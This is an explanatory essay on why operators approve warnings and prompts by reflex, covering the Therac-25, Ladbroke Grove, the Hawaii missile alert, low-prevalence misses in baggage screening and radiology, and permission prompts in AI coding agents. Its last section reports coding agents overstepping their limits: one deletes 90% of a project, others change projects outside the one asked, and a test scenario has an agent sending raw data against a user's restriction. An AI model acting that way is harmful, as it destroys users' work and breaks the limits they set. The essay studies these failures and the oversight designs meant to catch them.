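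The testimony about commonplace messages fits both habituation and the cry-wolf effect, but neither is needed to explain why the operators pressed P. The intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors and made them read low, so even an operator who thought carefully about the pause would have concluded that the patient still needed most of the dose. The Tyler operator ran to the second patient because she had evidence from outside the console, although the accident three weeks earlier may also have made her more wary. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents" and blame a design that relied on software for safety without an independent check.

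Regulators still thought that resuming was too easy. After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. That limit could not have helped the later patients, since the operators in Tyler and Yakima pressed P only once. In December 1986, after the US Food and Drug Administration insisted, AECL agreed to make all dose malfunctions suspend treatment and promised error messages that operators could understand.

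The most effective protection was hardware that worked without the operator. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault as the machine in Tyler. A physicist in Chicago discovered this because fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using his machine and edited the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25 that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use, which makes them less independent.

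### The warning horn in British trains

British train drivers also have a button to press, but pressing it is always the correct response. The Automatic Warning System uses magnets between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. If it is not, a horn sounds, and the driver has two or three seconds to press a button before the brakes apply automatically. Pressing it silences the horn and leaves a black-and-yellow disc on display as a reminder.

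Pressing the button also cancels the automatic braking, so the driver can pass the signal at any speed. The same horn sounds for a red signal, which means stop, and a yellow one, which means prepare to stop at the next signal. Suppose a driver hears the horn fifty times in a shift and only one of those signals is red. The driver should press the button all fifty times, and the press for the red signal is the same as the other 49. Over 230 shifts a year, that adds up to 11,500 presses.

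Acknowledging the horn easily becomes automatic because the driver must always respond to the same sound with the same movement, within seconds, or get an unwanted stop. The British railway industry has long recognised that drivers can press the button without taking in the signal. This is habit rather than habituation, because the driver may notice the horn every time but press the button without first looking at the signal and deciding how to drive.

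On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station in London passed a red signal, SN109, and collided with an incoming express at Ladbroke Grove. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to Turner (2024), writing for Britain's rail regulator. The commuter train's driver, Michael Hodder, was among the dead, so the inquiry under Lord Cullen had to infer what he had seen and believed.

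The warning system did not stop the train, so if it was working properly, Hodder must have acknowledged the horn. According to The Independent, experts working for the victims' relatives suggested before the inquiry opened that misaligned track equipment might have sounded the bell instead, which would have led him to believe the signal was clear.

Cullen attributed the error mainly to the signal. *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, quotes him rejecting the idea that Hodder knowingly passed it at red. He thought it more probable that Hodder believed he had permission to proceed. Overhead electrical equipment obstructed the view of SN109, its lights had an unusual layout, and low sunlight from behind the train made the signals harder to read. Hodder had also qualified as a driver only about two weeks before, but more experienced drivers had made the same error,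 and trains had passed SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years.

On Cullen's account, automatic acknowledgement may have contributed to the crash but was not the main failure. A driver who mistook the red signal for a yellow one would have expected the horn, and would have pressed the button even if he had given the horn his full attention. The horn could have exposed the error only if he had believed the signal was green. Hodder may have pressed the button without thinking, but nobody can tell that from the press alone.

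The later Train Protection and Warning System uses transmitters on the track to brake any train that passes a red signal. It needs no response from the driver, and acknowledging the horn does not prevent the braking. A train going too fast would still run a long way past the signal, so a second pair of transmitters measures its speed on the approach. The first of these starts a timer on the train, and the brakes apply if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out. With a timer of one second and transmitters 20 metres apart, this brakes any train travelling faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour.

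A train travelling at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 20 metres per second, with an emergency braking rate of 1.2 metres per second squared, it needs about 167 metres. Many British signals have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them as a safety margin. A train below the speed limit can therefore start braking as it passes the signal and still stop within that margin, while a faster train will have started braking before it reaches the signal.

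Turner writes that new mandatory safety measures followed the inquiry, but the government had already made regulations requiring this one in August 1999, two months before the crash. They required the system on much of the network by 2004. It has not eliminated driver error. Some drivers have reset the system after it stopped their trains and carried on without first speaking to the signaller, perhaps because they thought they had only been slow to acknowledge a horn.

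Automatic braking works here because the signalling equipment has the information it needs, which is whether the signal is red. The Therac-20's beam monitor could also measure what it needed to. A weapon system could block a shot in the same way when it has reliable information, such as the position of a friendly unit. It has no comparable information to block a shot at an ambulance that its own software has classified as a rocket launcher.

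### Hawaii: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. Later that month, James Wiley, a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, presented the agency's preliminary findings. Wiley explained that the alert began with an unannounced drill at the state's emergency management agency (*Remarks of James Wiley*, 2018).

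The night-shift supervisor, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, telephoned the officers who had just come on duty and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, contrary to the agency's procedures, it used the script for a real attack, including the words "this is not a drill". The day supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to oversee it.

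One officer opened a menu that listed templates for both test and live alerts, and chose a live one. The software displayed the question "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" This prompt had the same wording for test and live alerts and did not show the text of the message again. The officer clicked "yes", and nobody else had to approve the alert.

Officials at first described the alert as a slip. Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018) quoted the governor as saying that an "employee pushed the wrong button". In a written statement, the officer said they had sent the alert because they believed the attack was real, having heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* pointed out that this contradicted the earlier explanation.

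Which account is true matters because the prompt had a chance of catching the first error and almost none of catching the second. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said that the FCC could not fully judge whether the statement was true. He noted that the officer had correctly remembered a phrase from the recording, which shows that the officer heard the phrase but not that they believed it. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, gives the statement some further support. Colleagues reported that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

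By April the FCC had accepted the officer's account. Its final report, *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert*, found that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, the officer answered the prompt truthfully, because they were sure that they wanted to send the alert.

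Habituation to the prompt is possible but would add little to this explanation, because a person who believes that a missile is coming has a reason to click "yes" the first time they see the question. Oliveira found that staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times. The prompt had the same wording after each test, when "yes" was the right answer. But the 26 runs were spread over several shifts, the records did not show who had taken part in each, and the agency had used this software only since mid-December.

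Investigators found several weaknesses and recommended remedies for them, and the value of each depends on which error the officer made.

| Remedy | If the officer picked the wrong menu item | If the officer believed in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that names a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert" | Likely to expose the error | Describes exactly what the officer wants to send |
| Separate log-ins or colours for tests and live alerts | Likely to prevent the error | The officer would choose the live system |
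| Drill recordings without "this is not a drill" | No direct effect | Removes a likely source of the belief |
| Approval by a second person | Works if that person reads the selection | Works if that person knows it is a drill |

The new prompt, which Oliveira recommended, is clearly better than the old one. Someone who meant to send a test would have had a fair chance of noticing the words "real world", whereas the old wording gave even a careful reader no way to tell that they had chosen the wrong template. But on the FCC's final account, neither the new prompt nor a separate system for tests would have prevented this alert. To correct the officer's belief that the threat was real, the prompt would have had to show that a drill was under way. Similarly, neither measure would stop an air-defence crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that it believed was hostile.

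Changing the recording more directly addresses the belief that the attack was real. The FCC also recommended that agencies stop using "this is not a drill" in exercises, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). This change would not have delayed a genuine warning. Other remedies could delay one, and the Hawaii agency's checklist placed the public alert among the steps for the first five minutes.

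Approval by a second person is the only remedy in the table that could have worked against either error. The other officers had all heard "exercise" and knew there was no attack. The agency soon required two people for both tests and live alerts, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). Tests are far more common, so the second officer will nearly always be approving a test, and that approval could become as automatic as the first. A second approval also helps only if the second officer has independent information. A colleague who came in halfway through the recording would also have heard "this is not a drill" and might well have agreed to send the alert.

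## Rare threats in airport baggage screening

Airport baggage screeners look at an X-ray image of each bag and either clear it or stop it for a search. Almost no bag contains a bomb or a gun, so screeners, like a second officer approving public alerts, rarely see a case they should refuse. Clearing a bag corresponds to approving a target at a consent-to-fire prompt, and stopping it corresponds to refusing.

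*Prevalence* is the share of images that contain what the searcher is looking for. When prevalence is low, people miss a larger share of the threats that do appear, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*.

### How miss rates rise

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner drew wide attention to the effect in 2005. Volunteers searched for objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rayed bags, for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

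In a second experiment, about half the pictures contained something to find, but some kinds of object appeared much more often than others. People missed 11% of the objects that were in 44% of the pictures, 25% of those that were in 10% of the pictures, and 52% of those that were in 1%. Finding common objects often therefore did not keep people from missing the rare ones. Similarly, an operator who often refuses targets for one reason could still overlook a problem that rarely comes up.

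Lack of practice does not explain the effect. At 1% prevalence, people missed 41% of the 40 objects that appeared in 4,000 pictures. At 34% prevalence, they missed only 11% of the first 34 objects.

In earlier psychology experiments, people on watch missed rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly, so a moment's distraction was enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that screeners and radiologists look at images that stay in front of them until they choose to move on. People also miss even very dangerous road hazards more often when they are rare, according to *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024).

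### Misses that people can correct

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were motor errors. Someone who has pressed "nothing there" fifty times in a row may press it again just as they notice the object. People should be able to correct such a slip if they get the chance.

Twenty young adults looked for a tool among everyday objects such as toys and fruit. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

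| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

After people's corrections were counted, the miss rate no longer rose significantly as tools became rarer. People without the correction key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them they were wrong, which suggests they often knew. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, so a modest effect could have remained undetected.

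Wolfe's group replied in 2009 with three experiments that used realistic X-ray images of luggage. Letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect. Guns and knives in a packed bag are harder to recognise than a tool among toys, and people can't correct a miss if they never recognised the threat. The two groups' results are compatible if people mostly make slips in easy searches and mostly fail to recognise the object in hard ones.

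Such slips are a small problem at an airport because a screener who notices one can stop the belt and bring the bag back. An operator can also cancel a weapon release before taking the second of the two required actions, but after that it may be too late.

### Stricter judgments and shorter searches

In 2010, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed that searchers repeatedly make two kinds of decision. They pick out an item and decide whether it is a threat. If it is not, they decide whether to examine another item or stop searching. When threats are rare, people become stricter about what they call a threat, which is a shift in criterion. They also lower their *quitting threshold*, meaning that they search less before deciding there is nothing to find.

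Someone who hurries might make both kinds of change at once, so Wolfe and Van Wert needed a way to tell them apart. They put a threat in 98% of simulated bags. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) reprints their summary of the results. People raised more false alarms, so their criterion had moved in the opposite direction. If people simply rush whichever answer is usually right, they should also have answered "threat" faster, but they did not. The criterion can therefore change without haste.

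Rich, Kunar and colleagues, in *Exploring the boundaries of the low prevalence effect* (2008), report that earlier experiments by Wolfe's group found a shift in criterion but no significant change in sensitivity. Their own volunteers answered "nothing there" faster when only 1% of displays contained the object. They found the low prevalence effect even when the object differed from everything around it in a simple feature such as orientation, though the misses in that easy search had a different cause from those in a harder one.

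Eye movements provide some direct evidence of shorter searches. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as prevalence falls.

But early quitting cannot be the whole explanation. Collins and Schmidt (2026), in *Long-term memory and visual working memory targets exhibit distinct sensitivity and criterion*, cite evidence that people fail to recognise rare objects even when they look straight at them. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), which used moving displays, attributes the misses to a higher activation threshold, meaning roughly that an item has to stand out more before people examine it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded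 that most misses happened because their attention had drifted.

Extra time might therefore help an operator who stops looking too soon, but it would do little for one who looks straight at a problem without recognising it or who is thinking about something else.

### How strict an ideal screener would be

Requiring stronger evidence before stopping a bag can be sensible when threats are rare, and signal detection theory shows how much evidence an ideal decision-maker would require. Suppose a number *x* represents how suspicious a bag seems to the screener. For safe bags, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For bags with a threat, the curve has the same shape but its average is *d′*, the usual measure of sensitivity. The screener stops every bag whose *x* exceeds a criterion *k*.

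Let *p* be the prevalence of threats, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. To keep the total cost as low as possible, the screener should stop a bag when *x* is at least *β* times as likely to come from a threat as from a safe bag, where

*β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*M*)

For two bell curves of this kind, the best criterion is

*k* = *d′*/2 + (ln *β*)/*d′*

The first term is the neutral point, halfway between the two averages. The second term moves the criterion up when threats are rare and down when misses do serious harm. The screener catches a share Φ(*d′* − *k*) of the threats and stops a share Φ(−*k*) of the safe bags, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

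If *d′* is 2.5, half the bags contain a threat, and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, *β* is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so *k* is 1.25, and the screener catches Φ(1.25), or 89%, of the threats. At 1% prevalence, *β* is 99 and its logarithm is 4.595. Dividing that by 2.5 gives 1.84, which is added to 1.25 to raise *k* to 3.09. The screener then catches Φ(−0.59), or only 28%, of the threats.

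| Prevalence | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | *β* | *k* | Threats caught | Safe bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 3.09 | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 89.5% | 10.6% |

In 10,000 bags with 100 threats among them, the strict screener misses 72 threats and stops about 10 safe bags, making 82 errors. A neutral screener misses only 11 threats but stops nearly 1,050 safe bags. If every error counts equally, the strict screener does better despite missing most of the threats. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total is about 7,200 for the strict screener and 2,100 for the neutral one, and the best criterion is almost exactly neutral.

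The same arithmetic applies to a consent-to-fire prompt if one target in a hundred should be refused. An operator who has learned to treat every error alike could approve 72% of the bad targets and still be deciding as well as the evidence allows. Telling the operator that a bad approval is 100 times worse than a wrong refusal would fix this, but the operator would then refuse about one sound target in nine. If better information raised *d′* to 4, even an operator who weighs the errors equally would catch 80% of the bad targets and refuse fewer than one sound target in a thousand.

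Real observers shift less than the ideal one. In the 2005 experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30%, whereas the ideal observer's would rise from 11% to 72%. One likely reason is that people already regard a miss as worse than a false alarm. Rewards can strengthen this tendency. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare items, but that prevalence influenced them more than reward did when the two conflicted.

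People sometimes shift in the opposite direction. David Levari and others found in 2018 that as examples of a category became rarer, people widened the category to include more doubtful cases. Experiments with simple sorting tasks suggest that feedback determines which shift occurs. An operator who seldom learns whether an approval was right might therefore become more suspicious over time. But Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback and still found more misses when tools were rare, so a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent them.

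### Screeners, radiologists and players of a phone game

Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a 2013 study in which Wolfe and others tested newly trained airport screeners, who have more training and more at stake than students in a laboratory. They looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rayed bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Because the sets came in this order, practice may explain part of the later gain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite this study as one in which prevalence affected sensitivity, although the usual view is that it mainly affects the criterion.

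The best test of experienced professionals comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital. They spread these cases over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read the whole set in a laboratory session, knowing it was an experiment.

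The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so specialists who expected to find cancer could see them.

In the terms of the calculation above, sensitivity was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and the criterion moved from 0.16 above the neutral point to 0.28 below it. The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because the clinic figures rest on a single reading of each case. The criterion shifted by 0.44, which is much less than the ideal. With a *d′* of about 1.6, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% should move it by 4.595/1.6, or about 2.9. This ideal shift is the same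 however much worse the radiologists considered a miss than a false alarm, as long as they weighed the two errors the same way in both settings.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, so any difference in misses between them may not be due to prevalence alone. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced misses there. In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and others found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, however, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, as a shift in criterion would predict.

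Professionals are hard to test on extremely rare items because each one would have to examine thousands of images to see a few. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs instead used records from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Medical Xpress (2013) puts the size of the study at 20 million bag searches, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* puts it at about 200 million trials. Of the game's 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

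In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs describe a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold fall in an item's frequency lowers detection by about the same amount. The players were not trained screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Even so, 1% prevalence, the lowest in most laboratory studies, may be too high to show how badly people search for items that almost never appear.

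In one year's undercover tests, screeners at Los Angeles airport failed to stop agents carrying bomb parts in 75% of 70 attempts, and those at Chicago O'Hare failed in 60% of 75, according to Police Magazine (2007). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a 95% miss rate for screeners. Such tests can't show how many of the misses are due to rarity, because they don't include a comparison in which bomb parts are common. A disguised bomb may be hard to recognise however often bombs appear.

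### Threat image projection

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports can add artificial ones. *Threat image projection* inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags during live screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual system, which selects a threat from its library, chooses a position and angle in the bag, and blends the two images so that the colour and brightness reflect the materials that overlap. Another version shows a complete image of a different bag with a threat already inside. Staff can check each of these images for realism in advance, but this version works only where the screener can't see the actual bag.

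Screeners do not know in advance which images are artificial. When they flag one, the system immediately shows them that the threat was not real. It also records their responses and calculates their hit rate, the share of artificial threats they detected. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. American screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard also receive remedial training.

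A hit rate alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, because a screener could reach 100% by stopping every bag. But it does carry some information about skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners with higher hit rates also do better on a certification test of threat detection.

Artificial threats may also be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport, where the average hit rate was 88%. They judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws in how the threat was placed or aligned, such as a bomb that appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of all the images, in 65% of those where the threat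 appeared among loose items in a tray, and in 8% of those where it appeared inside a bag.

Screeners who learn to recognise these flaws could score well by looking for them instead of for threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would detect but is still useful for comparing screeners. The researchers could count only the flaws that screeners consciously noticed. Screeners rarely see real bombs, so they may not know when the colour of an artificial one is wrong.

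There is little public evidence that projection helps screeners detect real threats. Becker and colleagues report that, in earlier research by Ken Catchpole and others, detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways. Governments also keep the system's performance data secret, so outside researchers can't check how well it works now.

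Becker and colleagues tested the underlying idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Ordinary displays contained a T 10% of the time, and the students received no feedback on them. The researchers then scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Every extra display contained a T, and a red circle marked it after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the extra ones were present, and they still raised very few false alarms.

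That scheme raised the overall prevalence from 10% to 25%. An airport that copied it by putting an artificial threat in one bag out of six would soon have long queues. Inserting fewer threats may not be enough. In the mammography study, radiologists learned that a case was artificial if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, much as screeners do with projected threats. The inserted cases roughly tripled the prevalence of cancer, yet the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cases. The study did not measure what share of cancers they would have missed without the insertions.

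A further experiment showed a more serious limitation. Students looked for two rare letters, T and O. When all the inserted displays contained the same letter, the students found more of that letter in the ordinary displays but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain why. Students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had been seeing most often, and the extra displays did not lead them to examine more items.

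A screener who sees many artificial guns may therefore get better at finding guns but not at finding an unfamiliar bomb. Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixed library of guns, knives and bombs might prepare screeners to look for weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this with inserted images. Artificial wrong targets in a weapon operator's queue would have the same limitation, since their designers have to anticipate the mistakes that matter.

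The students benefited from the extra displays even without feedback. In a fourth experiment, one group received feedback and another did not. Together, they found the more frequently inserted letter 79% of the time, compared with 70% when the researchers inserted no displays. Students without feedback improved only on that letter, while those with feedback also improved somewhat on the less frequently inserted one. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra displays work mainly by making the letter seem more common, and recommend feedback because it ensures that people notice the letters they missed.

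Results from two other studies are mixed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) describes experiments that simulated video surveillance with several cameras. People missed about 45% of the threats when two occurred in two hours, but 25% when 25 occurred, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon*. By contrast, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

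### Practice blocks and other remedies

An airport could also give screeners a short session in which threats are common, then return them to ordinary bags. Wolfe's group tested seven possible remedies in 2007, and this was the only one that improved detection of rare threats, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The group gave people feedback during these short sessions but not during the rest of the search. The newly trained screeners in the 2013 study kept some of their improvement after the set in which threats were common, which suggests that the method can work with professionals.

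In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues also compared such a practice block with scattered insertions. Some students saw 50 extra displays in a single block halfway through, and half of those displays contained a T. These students improved about as much as those who saw the extra displays one at a time. A block keeps artificial threats out of the live queue, but the screener has to stop other work to do it. Scattered insertions let a supervisor follow performance through a shift and see when someone needs a break.

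In the 2007 experiments, the practice blocks also increased false alarms, as a shift in criterion would. Becker and colleagues found no increase and take this as a sign of better sensitivity. But their task was so easy that hardly anyone raised a false alarm under any condition, which left little chance of detecting a change in criterion. Searching real luggage is harder, so the 2007 result is probably the better guide for airports. An air-defence crew that practised on a block full of friendly aircraft might likewise refuse more of the hostile ones afterwards.

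Several more obvious remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them half the items at a time, or used an eye tracker to point out the areas they hadn't searched. Recording people on video improved their overall performance but didn't reduce the effect. Studies of having two people search the same image have had mixed results. This evidence gives little reason to expect that adding a delay or a second approver to a weapon console would reliably catch rare bad targets.

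Changing the question removed the effect in one experiment, where people chose the item that most resembled the object instead of saying whether the object was present. But that method flags something in every image, including the safe ones. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was the object, the effect came back.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports two more ways to reduce the effect. False feedback would be hard to use where people's safety depends on the answer, because operators who found out that the system had misled them about their performance might stop believing its other messages.

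## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Programmers who use AI coding agents judge actions proposed by a machine, as military operators do when software nominates their targets. A *coding agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands on the user's computer. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through it in steps. Before a step that could do damage, the software shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. One task can produce dozens of these prompts. An approved command runs with the user's privileges, and the agent uses the result to choose its next step.

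Unlike drug alerts, a coding agent's prompts also cover routine steps, so approval is nearly always right, as it is at a consent-to-fire prompt. The rare bad command may publish confidential data or permanently delete work. Developers call the loss of attention from answering so many prompts *approval fatigue*. Research on it is recent and consists mostly of users' accounts of their own behaviour, voluntarily posted incident reports, and figures from a company that sells an agent.

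### How often users approve, and what they miss

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published two figures for the share of permission prompts that users approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Like override rates for drug alerts, these figures can't show whether anyone read the prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, but this is only weak evidence that they read plans more carefully than commands, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a different approach.

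An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, so testers who had already answered 50 may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones, though the two groups are not directly comparable.

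The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most prompts with automated screening, so it had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

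### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring". Another said careful checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

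In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures may understate the problem, because people habituate without noticing. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

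About three-quarters of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nurses similarly judge which alarms can wait. Such selective checking works only if the user can recognise a risky request from what the prompt displays.

### Prompts that leave out the deciding fact

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The paper found that the user's role as reviewer contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched the prompts off, a setting often called "YOLO mode", and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Six reports fell into both groups.

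In most of these 105 cases, the user never saw a prompt, so they did not reflexively approve a particular one. Zhong and colleagues say users switched prompts off because answering hundreds in a session was a burden. The reports come mainly from complaints on software forums, so they cannot show how often approval goes wrong, or whether users who kept the prompts on fared better.

Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. As with Hawaii's old confirmation prompt, even an attentive user may not be able to tell what approval will do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Another agent, which had to replace one word in a file, asked permission for a command with several clauses of error handling.

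*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what a prompt should show. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look acceptable, so the user can recognise the violation only if they know how the agent made the file.

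The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each, but do not report randomising the assignment. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
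| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Sensitivity, by the measure used for baggage screening, rose from about 1.3 with the shortest prompt to 1.8 with the fullest. The criterion also moved closer to neutral, so people became readier to refuse as well as better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence statement's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with an interval that included zero. Decisions took twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest. People judged only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so they had little chance to become habituated.

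### Permissions, plans and sandboxes

The quickest way to stop the prompts is to approve a whole class of commands, either for a session or permanently. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can carry out almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

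A user who grants broad permission no longer gets to review later commands that differ from the ones they had in mind. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline.

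Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The user can judge whether the approach makes sense before the agent starts, but gives up control over how the agent carries it out. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one result and got a different one. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too.

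A *sandbox* is an environment in which the agent can act without asking permission, because the system blocks access to anything outside it. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code and reported that it cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. That figure does not show whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully.

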